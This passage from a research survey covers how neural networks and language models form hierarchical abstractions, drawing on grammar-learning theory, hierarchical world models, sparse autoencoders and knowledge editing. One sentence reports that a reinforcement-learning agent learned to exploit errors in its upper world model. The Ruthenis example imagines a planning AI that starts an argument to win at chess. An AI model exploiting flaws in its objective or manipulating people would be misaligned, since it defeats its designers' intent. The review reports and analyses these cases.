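In both theories, a network learns the strongest correlations first, but the predicted orders are opposite because the data differ. A learner can tell from an animal's properties that it is an animal without knowing what a bird is, but a high-level symbol in the grammar is hard to detect until the learner has grouped the strings below it. Ruthenis's "tree" is more like "animal", since trunks and leaves are visible in every species. The best evidence that networks build higher levels from lower ones therefore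 comes from the grammar data, which are less like Ruthenis's example.

Architecture also affects how fast a network learns. A convolutional network reuses its detectors at every position, so it can pool evidence from the whole sequence. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted that it would therefore improve faster as training data increased than a transformer, which does not have this reuse built in, and their experiments confirmed the prediction.

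Later work has made the setting more realistic. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) lists extensions of the grammar to trees of varying shape and a test of its scaling laws on natural language. It also cites evidence that transformers learn correlations at successively larger scales, and that on fixed trees they can learn to infer the hidden symbols in a single upward pass. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) summarises a related result that a limited training set gives a network an effective context window, beyond which correlations are too weak to detect. A network with too little data would therefore learn only the lower levels of a hierarchy.

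The data in all these experiments came from a hierarchy. Real data often also fit a simpler explanation, and Cagnetta and colleagues cite studies in which neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical explanation over the simpler one.

### Levels in a world model

The upper symbols of a grammar cover long stretches of a sequence, so they change slowly. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses this to explain why a transformer's activations stay correlated over time. Its transformer learned from 268 million sentences of 32 symbols each. The top symbol covers the whole sentence, and the lowest hidden symbols cover two positions each. The results come from one grammar and one training run.

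World models with several levels also rely on a link between abstraction and slowness. Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott stacked two models in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with the upper model taking longer time steps. The system could make decisions at both levels, but its final results were no better than those of conventional methods. One problem was that the agent learned to exploit errors in the upper model.

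Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) had more success with *H-JEPA*, a stack of up to four levels. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns to predict its own representation of a future image instead of the pixels, so it can leave out details it cannot predict. In the simulated environments, the lowest level predicts 5 time steps ahead, and the levels above it predict 10, 20 and 40. Each upper level receives only the representations from the level below.

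One of the environments has four rooms, a dot that the agent controls, and a second dot that moves smoothly but teleports to a random place about once every 35 time steps. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to read both positions from each level. The agent's position was easy to read at all four levels, but the second dot's became harder to read at each higher level. If a teleport is equally likely at every moment, there is a 13% chance of one within the lowest level's prediction step and a 68% chance within the highest level's. The second dot's position is therefore of little use for predictions at the upper levels, because it will probably soon be out of date. Similarly, when the agent was a four-legged robot in a maze, the upper levels retained its position but lost much of the detail about its legs.

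This selective loss occurred only in some environments. For each environment, Zhang and colleagues measured the ratio between the rates at which the fastest and slowest parts of the scene changed. In the four rooms, the maze and an environment with a humanoid robot, the ratio was between 3.1 and 12.7, and the second level lost information about the fast parts. In three environments where a robot or a controlled dot manipulates objects, the ratio was between 1.2 and 1.6, and the second level kept almost everything. One would expect this pattern if each level drops whatever it can't predict. When everything changes at a similar rate, a longer time step makes all parts of the scene harder to predict by a similar amount, so no part stands out as the one to drop.

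The evidence for this explanation is a correlation across six environments. Zhang and colleagues say there is little selective abstraction at ratios below 2, but no environment had a ratio between 1.6 and 3.1, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. They also note that fast motion can be predictable if it is regular. The environments with low ratios also differ from the others in that they all involve moving objects, while the others involve moving around.

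The upper levels affect behaviour. In the maze, planners reached their goal in 18% of trials with one level and 73% with three. Part of this gain comes from splitting a long task into short ones. To isolate the rest, Zhang and colleagues kept the lowest level's predictions and changed only the representation in which the planner measured its distance from the goal. With a two-level model in the four rooms, success rose from 9% to 39% when the planner measured this distance at the upper level. The same change did not clearly help in two of the object-moving environments, where the upper levels had discarded little information.

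H-JEPA meets the use test in the sense that its upper representations improve its plans, although nobody has edited one and checked the effect on the details below. It meets the construction test by design, since its designers fixed the number of levels and the length of their steps, and the network learned only what to keep at each level. Much of what it learned was to discard information, as the agent's position was already readable at the lowest level. The clearest sign of something new comes from one three-level model of the maze. At its lowest level, distances between representations were a poor guide to how far apart two distant places were. At the upper levels, these distances increased gradually along the corridors, more like walking distance.

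Which features a network keeps also depends on its training data. In videos of real robots, where the room and lighting changed between recordings, the background was the easiest thing to predict. The network represented which scene it was seeing but not the robot, until Zhang and colleagues also trained it to infer the robot's actions from pairs of successive representations. Two networks that both keep slow-changing, predictable features could therefore form different upper levels from different recordings of the same activity.

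### A learner that builds on its own abstractions

H-JEPA has a fixed number of levels, but a learner could also add a level whenever it finds a further regularity in its existing abstractions. *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences* (Wu, Dayan and colleagues, 2024) describes a program called HVM that does this for sequences of symbols. HVM manipulates explicit symbols and isn't a neural network.

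HVM repeats two operations. It joins two neighbouring items into a chunk if they occur together more often than expected by chance, and it groups several chunks under a variable if they appear between the same neighbours. For example, if ABC and DC both occur after A and before ED, HVM creates a variable V that stands for either one. It then adds "A, V, ED" to its dictionary as a new chunk, which can become part of larger chunks or a member of a later variable. A variable whose members contain other variables is an abstraction over abstractions, and the program records exactly how it arose. Wu (2025), in *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo*, argues more generally that these two operations can build complex knowledge from simple parts.

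Learning more layers of variables improved HVM's predictions on new sequences but increased uncertainty about which concrete symbols would fill each variable. HVM also assigned a much higher probability to a sample of speech to children than an otherwise similar program that learned only chunks did.

Wu and colleagues compared HVM with 112 people who had to remember sequences of 12 colours. During 40 training trials, a control group always saw the same sequence. For a second group, three of the 12 positions varied, and each could hold any of three colours. The second group then recalled new sequences with variable positions faster than the control group did. The less probable a sequence was according to HVM, the longer people took to recall it, with a correlation of 0.86 during training and 0.7 on the new sequences.

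The researchers also gave the sequences, written as letters, to GPT-2, three versions of Llama 2 and two versions of Llama 3. None of the models predicted the new sequences better after seeing training sequences with variable positions than after seeing ones with fixed positions. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current models. They also had to learn the pattern from a prompt, without weight updates.

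More basically, the comparison is weak evidence for second-order abstraction because the program that learned only chunks also did better after the variable training, so a learner can show this benefit without forming variables. The experiment also required only one layer of variables, so it didn't test whether people or language models build further variables on top of that layer.

HVM clearly passes the construction test, and it uses its variables to interpret new sequences. It finds the levels itself, although its designers supplied the two operations that create them. Convergence is doubtful. Wu and colleagues point out that the data do not uniquely determine the hierarchy that produced them, and that later abstractions depend on earlier ones. Two copies of the program that processed the same sequences in different orders might therefore build different upper levels.

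### Shape bias in networks

Neural networks can also develop a shape bias like that of toddlers, which is an abstraction over rules, whereas HVM's variables are categories of sequences. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) trained small networks to name artificial objects that varied in shape, colour and texture, with shape alone determining the name. They then tested whether the networks would match unfamiliar objects by shape. The bias appeared after as few as three examples of each of four categories. As in children, its appearance predicted when a network would begin to learn new names faster.

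A network can probably generalise in this way without a separate level for rules. All the names depend on the same early weights, so if training on four names makes those weights more sensitive to shape, the network will also be more sensitive to shape when it learns a fifth. The behaviour shows that the network uses something equivalent to the rule, but not that it derived it by comparing the rules for individual names. The architecture had no built-in level for such a rule, and the experimenters' choice of names determined which rule the network learned.

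Networks trained on photographs often learn to classify objects by texture rather than shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested people and image networks on pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People mostly went by shape and the networks mostly by texture. When the researchers repainted the training photographs in random artistic styles, which made texture a poor guide to the category, a network with the same architecture learned to rely on shape.

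## Category hierarchies inside language models

In the experiments with artificial data, researchers could compare a network with the hierarchy that had produced its training examples. Ordinary text has no known hierarchy to compare against, so researchers looking for levels in a language model have either searched it for a hierarchy that people wrote down or used a tool that extracts features without a predefined list of concepts.

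### From a category to a vector

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, used a borrowed hierarchy. Their method depends on how a language model picks its next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's layers turn the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x). The model also stores a vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary. The better a token's vector lines up with the vector for the text, the more probable the token is:

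P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Adding a vector v to the text vector λ(x) changes the log odds between two tokens by the dot product of v with the difference between the tokens' vectors, whatever the text is. Park and colleagues first shift and rescale the token vectors so they are centred on zero and vary equally in every direction. This step, called whitening, doesn't affect the model's predictions as long as the text vectors are changed to match.

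In Park and colleagues' account, adding a vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely and change nothing else. It should not make mammals more likely relative to birds, because it would then be partly a vector for "mammal". So every animal word must have the same dot product with the "animal" vector, and with a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero. They set the vector's length so that the squared length equals the dot product shared by the animal words.

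In two dimensions, for example, mammal words could be at (1, 1), bird words at (1, −1) and all other words at (0, 0). The table shows how much adding each vector would raise the scores of the three groups.

| Added vector | Mammal words | Bird words | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal", (1, 0) | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| "Mammal", (1, 1) | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| The step from "animal" to "mammal", (0, 1) | +1 | −1 | 0 |

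The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a refinement, orthogonal to "animal", that changes only the balance among animals. Park and colleagues prove that, if vectors with the required properties exist, the step from any parent category to its child is orthogonal to the parent, and the next step down is orthogonal to the one before it.

They tested the prediction on WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. For each category, they collected all the words below it, so "dog" counted as both a mammal and an animal. They kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small open language model. They then estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words and checked it on the rest.

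On a scale where 1 means full membership and 0 means none, the held-out words averaged close to 1 for most categories, and random words averaged close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors among the words, the average for held-out words also fell to about 0. The members of most WordNet categories therefore share something in the model's vocabulary. The steps from parent to child were also close to orthogonal to the parent, as predicted. A larger model, LLaMA-3-8B, gave similar results.

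Park and colleagues also calculated how adding these vectors would change the model's predictions. Moving from "plant" towards "animal" raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, but the change varied across pairs of words, with a standard deviation of 1.2. A change of that size multiplies or divides the odds for a particular pair by more than three, so the vector still made some individual words more likely relative to others.

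### Right angles between nonsense categories

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these right angles are weak evidence of what a model has learned, because nearly any two directions in a high-dimensional space are close to orthogonal. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.02 of zero.

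They ran Park and colleagues' code on categories that should not form a neat hierarchy. When the categories were emotions, words for joy came out roughly orthogonal to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The results were much the same with five categories that each contained about a hundred unrelated objects, and when they replaced the trained token vectors with random ones.

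Part of the explanation in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* concerns whitening. If a space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors orthogonal, whatever the model has learned. Suppose the tokens are the letters a to f, with orthogonal vectors of length 1. Let a, b and c be "bleggs", and let a be the only "lant", a kind of blegg. If the vector for "blegg" is the average of its three letters' vectors, its dot product with a is 1/3. Its squared length is also 1/3, so the step from "blegg" to "lant" is exactly orthogonal to "blegg". The paper uses the sum instead of the average, and the relation fails for the sum, but the argument works with the average. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so in practice the effect can only be approximate.

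In a forum reply to an earlier version of the objection, Park pointed to new control experiments. One replaced each category's parent with a randomly chosen category, after which the cosines were far from zero. This control is easy to pass, though, because the step from one vector to another subtracts the first vector. If two unrelated vectors are orthogonal and have the same length, the step has a cosine of −0.71 with the first.

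The shuffled token vectors are a better control, equivalent to using nonsense categories with the same nesting as the real ones. For example, a child category might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", while its parent also contains "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The steps between these categories were also orthogonal, as with the bleggs, because the parent includes all the child's words. To remove this effect, Park and colleagues estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so the child's sample was no longer entirely contained in the parent's. The cosines for real categories stayed near zero, while those for shuffled ones moved to around −0.2. A direct calculation gives a similar figure, −0.24, for plain averages of unrelated vectors when the child has half of its parent's words.

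The real categories passed this test because their words have something in common, so two samples of animal words give nearly the same vector. The average of a nonsense category depends much more on which words are in the sample. The test therefore counters the claim that any set of categories would look the same, but the held-out words had already shown that the real categories have shared content. The right angles add less information. If a parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors, weighted by their numbers of words, then the dot products between the parent and the steps to its children must average to zero under the same weights, though each one need not be small. When they are all small, mammals, birds and reptiles are about equally "animal" in the model's vocabulary.

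If the content of "animal" can be recovered from the vector for any kind of animal, then "animal" satisfies redundancy over those kinds, which is one of the two conditions for a natural latent. The geometry doesn't test the other condition, mediation, because a trained model has one fixed vector for each category and no distribution over possible vectors.

### The same geometry from word counts

The categories may be real even if the model has no special way of representing hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* starts from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. In the curve the paper fits to this relationship, the association between two words falls by about 71% with each step between them in the tree.

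The curve is enough to predict how word vectors will be arranged. For example, in a hierarchy of seven words, "organism" divides into "animal" and "plant", "animal" into "bird" and "fish", and "plant" into "flower" and "tree". The pattern that all seven words share has a calculated strength of 3.5, and the pattern that separates animals from plants has a strength of 2.7. The patterns that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees each have a strength of 1.8. Saxe and colleagues' deep linear networks learned distinctions of this type in the same order, from broad to fine.

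The paper tested the predictions on up to 5,000 small trees from WordNet for each starting word, using vectors from Gemma-2B and from word2vec, an older method based on word co-occurrence. Both sets of vectors matched the theory much better than after shuffling. The paper then applied Park and colleagues' test to vectors calculated from the fitted curve alone, without a language model. The steps from parent to child were again nearly orthogonal to the parent.

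Pairwise word statistics can produce right angles, so right angles are not evidence of a mechanism designed for hierarchies. The theory doesn't describe how a transformer develops the same arrangement, and it leaves out words whose meaning depends on context. Like Park and colleagues' study, it also concerns the vectors for output tokens. Those vectors are fixed once training ends, so they show how the vocabulary is organised but not what the model computes as it reads.

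*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies the intermediate layers and includes multi-token names, such as Babe Ruth as an example of a baseball player. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* cites it as evidence that a linear transformation can predict the internal representation of a general concept from that of a specific one. But the researchers fit the transformation themselves, so this shows that the information is available, not that the model applies a similar transformation.

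### How a sparse autoencoder divides activations

WordNet can only reveal categories that its compilers thought of. A sparse autoencoder needs no list of categories. It takes a vector of activations x from one place in a language model, converts it into a longer list of feature strengths f, and tries to rebuild x from them:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ sets negative values, and often small positive ones, to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activations that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

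‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, S(f) penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, and λ controls the size of the penalty. Researchers then look at the text that activates a feature and try to describe what it represents.

The researcher chooses how many features an autoencoder has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. Reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as the dictionaries grew, while the average number of features active at once stayed between 35 and 44.

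A larger dictionary often splits a broad feature into narrower ones. In one case that Leask and colleagues cite, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. The penalty for using more features at once can cause splitting that looks hierarchical even when there is no hierarchy. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two features to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one, so it incurs a lower penalty even though "blue square" adds no information to "blue" and "square".

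The same incentive can keep the feature for a general concept from activating on some instances of that concept. Suppose that the activations for a fir consist of a "tree" component and an orthogonal component for what distinguishes firs, as in Park and colleagues' geometry. If both components have length 1, the autoencoder can reconstruct them with two features whose strengths add up to 2, or with a single "fir" feature that points along their sum and has a strength of 1.41. The single feature results in a lower penalty, whether the penalty counts active features or adds up their strengths. The "tree" feature then doesn't activate on firs, but it still activates on any species that has no feature of its own.

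Researchers call this absorption because the specific feature has taken over part of the general feature's role. An inactive "tree" feature is therefore not evidence that the model has failed to represent a fir as a tree. In Ruthenis's toy shop example, the dictionary has stored the complete "toy car" rather than the factor that distinguishes cars from other toys. Park and colleagues suggest looking for features for the steps between categories, which would be easier to separate than the categories themselves.

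Leask and colleagues tested how much of a larger dictionary is new by inserting its features into a smaller one. A feature that reduced the reconstruction error carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that increased the error duplicated information already there. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted features by how closely each one's direction matched any direction in the smaller dictionary. When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the larger dictionary's features had no close match, including one for the phrase "make sure". Many of the others were finer versions or combinations of existing features. Because a larger dictionary adds new features as well as refining and combining existing ones, one can't treat the two dictionaries as neighbouring levels of a hierarchy.

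### Features of features

Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions from one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, to rebuild those directions from a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents". This is the closest experiment to an abstraction over abstractions, because the second autoencoder is trained on features that the first has already found, rather than on activations from text. Each feature counts once, however often it appears in text.

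On average, the second autoencoder used four meta-latents for each feature. Simple division then implies that each meta-latent contributed to about 85 features. Leask and colleagues describe some of the results:

| Original feature | Meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, words that start with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities, words that start with R, references to Ireland, sports leagues |
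| Android operating system | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

"Scientist" summarizes features for particular scientists and scientific subjects, so it looks like a second-order abstraction. But the capital E reflects only how Einstein's name is spelled. A language model has to predict spelling as well as meaning, and the second autoencoder picks up whatever its examples share. The table also lists each feature under several headings that do not contain one another, which fits a partial order better than a tree.

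The meta-latents explained 55% of the variance in the original directions. A good summary should leave some variance unexplained, since it should omit details that belong to Einstein alone. The other 45% could be such details or shared structure that the autoencoder missed, and we can't tell which from this figure.

Leask and colleagues checked that the decompositions made sense by having GPT-4o-mini describe each feature and each meta-latent. They then gave it the descriptions of one feature's meta-latents and asked it to pick that feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time over 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random features, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to pick the right one. The test shows that the decompositions are meaningful, but it is a weak check on whether they are correct.

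Many meta-latents had directions close to those in a dictionary of 3,072 features that Leask and colleagues had trained on GPT-2's activations with an ordinary autoencoder. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such a dictionary and retrained just the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

The two routes thus produced similar general directions, just as a learner in the imaginary forest could reach "tree" from the species latents or from well-chosen groups of trees. This similarity is some evidence that the general directions are not an accident of one procedure, especially as specific concepts appeared at very different frequencies in the two autoencoders' inputs. But it also means that the general features can be found without the specific ones, so the experiment can't show which route GPT-2 takes.

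Leask and colleagues describe specific features as compositions of more general ones, so that "Einstein" combines features such as "scientist" and "German". In Ruthenis's account, general concepts instead summarize specific ones, as "tree" summarizes the tree species. The same pattern of activations fits both descriptions.

### Autoencoders with levels built in

Other researchers have changed the autoencoder so that it arranges its features into levels during training. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews several designs. One group, named after Matryoshka dolls, uses nested dictionaries. A small set of features has to rebuild the activations alone, and so does each larger set that contains the one before it. Because the smallest set can't depend on specific features to fill the gaps in general ones, training encourages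 it to cover broad concepts fully. Another design first makes a rough reconstruction and then repeatedly adds features to account for what is left.

*Digging Deeper* (2026) gives each specific feature an explicit parent. The upper level is an ordinary dictionary, and every feature in it has a small dictionary of its own. The autoencoder keeps the most active upper features for a given input, then looks for more specific features only in their dictionaries, so a specific feature can't contribute unless its parent is active. This makes the result easy to read as a hierarchy, but the link between parent and child activity is imposed by the autoencoder's design and is not a finding about the language model.

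Even in dictionaries without this restriction, activity alone does not reliably show which features are parents of which. A common test treats one feature as the parent of another if the second is active only when the first is. A feature for English prose would pass as the parent of almost every feature that responds to English words, whatever they mean. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports pairs of features that pass the test although their meanings are unrelated. Its method also requires the directions of both features to align with the model's representation of the more specific concept. The method assigns children to parents during training, so the shape of the tree is not fixed in advance.

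Grandien and colleagues propose a fuller set of requirements and use them to compare existing designs. Apart from asking that each feature be understandable, they require the following, with "tennis" and "tennis racket" as an example of a parent and child:

| Requirement | What it means in the example |
|---|---|
| Abstractness | The images that activate "tennis" are more varied than those that activate "tennis racket" |
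| Similar siblings | "Tennis racket" and "tennis serve" respond to related images |
| Implication | When "tennis racket" is active, so is "tennis" |
| Dominance | When both are active, "tennis" is usually at least as strong |
| Refinement | When "tennis" is active, one of its children usually is too |
| Correlation | When its children are more active, "tennis" is also more active |

Implication detects the kind of absorption described above, in which the parent feature stops activating. The correlation requirement detects a milder form, in which the parent weakens as the child gets stronger but never reaches zero. For example, suppose that the "tennis racket" direction includes half a unit of "tennis", and that an image contains one unit of "tennis" in total. The "tennis" feature has to supply 0.9 units when the racket feature has a strength of 0.2, but only 0.5 when the racket is clear enough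 to bring its feature to full strength.

Grandien and colleagues applied these measures to autoencoders trained on visual data. They found that the features generally provided material for sensible hierarchies, but that good hierarchical structure was hard to achieve. Both forms of absorption consistently lowered its quality, including in autoencoders designed to produce levels. They did not test language models, where the size of the problem could differ. The cause should carry over, because autoencoders for language models also have to rebuild activations from as few features as possible.

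### Levels in the model or in the tool

There is good evidence that language models contain general categories. Park and colleagues could predict the category membership of held-out words, and different autoencoders produced similar general directions for GPT-2. The division into separate levels depends much more on researchers' choices. A larger dictionary moves the boundary between general and specific, and some designs fix the number of levels before training. Absorption, by contrast, can make a hierarchy that exists in the model look broken. Researchers therefore can't assume that a tree of features, tidy or untidy, directly reflects the model's structure.

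WordNet also imposes its own structure. Some of its categories have more than one parent, but Park and colleagues used only one parent for each child category, and the co-occurrence study turned WordNet into a tree before measuring distances. If a model contains several hierarchies that don't fit together, as the theory allows, these methods would detect only the one they test for. Meta-latents do not have this restriction, which may be why Einstein appeared under so many headings.

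The construction test is whether the model computes the general concept from the specific ones. Neither Park and colleagues nor Leask and colleagues tested this, and their methods can't show whether it happens. Park and colleagues' token vectors are stored weights, so the model doesn't compute one from another when it runs. The autoencoders in Leask and colleagues' meta-latent experiment describe a single layer of GPT-2, and features in one layer are different parts of the same vector, so none is an input to another.

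To run the test, an experimenter would have to suppress the species features in an early layer and check a "tree" feature in a later layer, then repeat this with the same number of unrelated features as a control.

Absorption makes even this experiment hard to interpret. If the early "fir" feature has absorbed part of "tree", suppressing it also removes tree information that the model may have taken straight from the text. The later "tree" feature would then fail even if the model had never derived it from the species. The experimenter could avoid this by removing only the difference between "fir" and "tree", leaving the "tree" component in place. If the later feature still responded normally, it would not depend on the details that distinguish one species from another. If it failed, the model would need those details to form its later concept of a tree. That would be much better evidence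 of construction than any arrangement of features within one layer.

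## Whether a change to a category reaches its members

The use test is whether a change to a category carries over to its members. If a language model answers questions about particular cheeses partly from what it has stored about cheese in general, then changing that general information should also change its answers about cheddar, brie and feta. If a model came to treat cobras as a kind of dog, its answers should also imply that cobras bark.

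### The argument for a unified world model

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis argues that a capable learner should keep its knowledge in a single connected world model, where a change in one place carries over to whatever depends on it. The example is an AI system that plays chess and argues with people. If the two activities never affect each other, the system can use a separate model for each. But if an opponent can talk during the game, their moves may reveal how they think, and a heated argument may distract them from the board. A system that can plan might start an argument to win the game. Since it can't know in advance which facts it will need for a plan, it benefits from keeping them all in one place.

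This is an argument about what would be useful, and Ruthenis acknowledges that the evidence at the time pointed the other way. That evidence came from ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for changing a single fact in a model's weights. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model wrote about the tower as if it stood there, but didn't mention the tower when prompted about Rome. The edits about cheese that failed to reach particular kinds of cheese also used ROME.

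Ruthenis offers three explanations. Current models may have a unified world model that researchers have not yet seen properly. Such a model may become useful only at a higher level of capability. Or there may be no pressure to form one. Ruthenis expects the truth to be a mixture of the first two.

### How an edit works

ROME treats one of the model's weight matrices, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k is the vector that enters the matrix when the model reads the subject of a fact, and the value Wk is what comes out. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) outlines, an editor starts with a subject, a relation and a new answer, such as "Emmanuel Macron", "is the President of" and "England". The editor finds the subject's key k\* and a value v\* that leads the model to give the new answer, then adds a matrix Δ such that

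(W + Δ)k\* ≈ v\*

Δ has rank one, which means that it can push the output in only one direction. One can write it as (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ, where u is a vector with uᵀk\* = 1. For any other key k, the output then changes by

(uᵀk)(v\* − Wk\*)

If uᵀk is 0.1 for "cheddar", an edit to "cheese" affects "cheddar" at a tenth of its full strength, which may be too little to change any answer. ROME also computes u to disturb other stored associations as little as possible. How far the edit spreads within this layer therefore depends on how similarly the layer encodes the two words, not on whether the model has learned that cheddar is a cheese.

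The model might still recognise cheddar as a cheese and then look up the edited fact. A transformer runs through its layers in order, so this can work only if the recognition happens before the edited layer or the model first writes out the word "cheese".

The failure to reverse has a similar explanation. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the paper that introduced ROME, notes that a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from the same fact stated the other way round, so changing both takes two edits.

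### Early benchmarks

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) measured how well edits spread to related facts. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, has 4,000 edits based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the brother should also gain Prince as a sibling, and the professions of Prince's siblings should include the brother's. The benchmark also tests whether the edit leaves Prince's mother unchanged. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had successfully inserted the new fact, and only questions for which the model could already state the relevant facts.

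Three methods that change weights, including ROME, averaged between 38% and 66% across models. Simply telling the model to imagine that the new fact was true worked better, beating ROME by 29 percentage points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA. The model had kept its old answer in only 20.5% of them, gave a reply such as "unknown" in 45%, and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in the rest. The edits had often disturbed the related facts without correctly updating them.

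Most of these questions follow links between individuals, so they provide little evidence about categories. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) is a benchmark that tests categories more directly. Each of its 976 edits moves a familiar thing into a new category, for example by making a pit bull a kind of cat. Multiple-choice questions then test both the properties that should change and the ones that cats and dogs share. Powell and colleagues ran the benchmark on Llama-2 7B. They also gave 19 people a sample of the questions and asked them to imagine that the new classification was true.

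| Method | Accepts the new category | Correct on properties that should change | Correct on properties that should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3% | 14% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 23% | 73% |
| ROME | 78% | 43% | 76% |
| Statement in the prompt | 100% | 47% | 91% |
| People | – | 86% | 91% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so fine-tuning taught the model the new category but not that category's properties. ROME did better but still performed far worse than people.

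The score for the prompt is the most informative because a prompt doesn't change the weights, so a badly placed weight change can't explain why the model got only 47%. The model may have stored "barks" directly with familiar dogs, which competed with what it could infer from "cat". Edits did work slightly better on rarer subjects, such as the Pekingese, about which a model has presumably stored less. With ROME, however, the difference was only 45% against 40%.

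### Changing the category itself

TAXI changes which category a member belongs to. In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) came closest to the cheese example, where the category itself changes. They replaced the definition of each of 452 concepts with that of another and tested whether the concepts' 8,767 instances still belonged. For example, if "publisher" no longer means a company that prints and distributes books, Victoria University Press should no longer count as one.

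Fine-tuning changed Llama-2-7B-Chat's definition every time but changed fewer than 1% of its judgements about instances. ROME changed about a third of those judgements in Llama-2-7B-Chat and only about 11% in Mistral-7B. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) reports the same pattern with ROME: the definition changes, but the model still classifies the old instances as members.

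These results are weaker evidence against inheritance than they appear. Suppose a model learned that publishers are very tall buildings and inferred that Victoria University Press is a very tall building. The change to the category would have reached its member, as the use test requires, but the model would score zero because it still classified the press as a publisher. Wang and colleagues measured whether a new definition removes members from a category, but a person who hears something surprising about cheese would not normally conclude that cheddar is no longer a cheese.

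Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested inheritance itself in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, although they put the new information in the prompt. They told four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, that dogs, for example, are "daxable", an invented property, and asked whether corgis are daxable. The models answered correctly for 79% to 90% of pairs. Half of the pairs were unrelated, so guessing or always answering yes would score 50%. This is much better than Llama-2's result on TAXI. The models were newer and trained to follow instructions, but it probably also helped that they had learned nothing earlier about which dogs are daxable.

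Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the activations responsible. They ran a model on two prompts, one pairing a category with a member, such as birds and robins, and one pairing it with a nonmember, such as birds and orchids. They copied part of the activations from one run into the other and checked whether the answer changed to match. With the best choice of part, the answer matched their prediction in 80% to 90% of cases.

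But this part of the activations represents similarity as well as category membership. By one measure based on human judgements, a bee is more similar to birds in general than a penguin is. When Rodriguez and colleagues used only pairs where similarity and membership conflicted in this way, the success rate fell to 63–67%. With a second measure, based on word meanings, it fell only to 81–85%. The models therefore do pass properties from a category to its members, but partly according to how much each member resembles the category.

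### Newer results on edits and training

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that changes to weights do spread, though often to the wrong places. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) edited 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters at three levels of a hierarchy, from broad concepts to specific entities. Edits to specific entities could reach nearly perfect accuracy from few examples, while edits to broad concepts levelled off at a lower accuracy. An edit to a broad concept has to change more facts to count as a success, so this gap doesn't show that the models lack broad concepts. Edits also altered related knowledge that should have stayed the same, but Luo and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this happened more at higher or lower levels. They also found that step-by-step reasoning can help an edit generalise, perhaps because writing out the intermediate steps gives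 the model another chance to look up the edited fact.

*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) studies which other facts change unintentionally when one fact is edited, using 11,427 facts from many fields. Edits affected facts far outside the intended area, and the overlap between the model's representations of two facts helped predict whether editing one would disturb the other. This fits how a rank-one edit works, since it has more effect on facts whose keys are similar to the edited fact's key.

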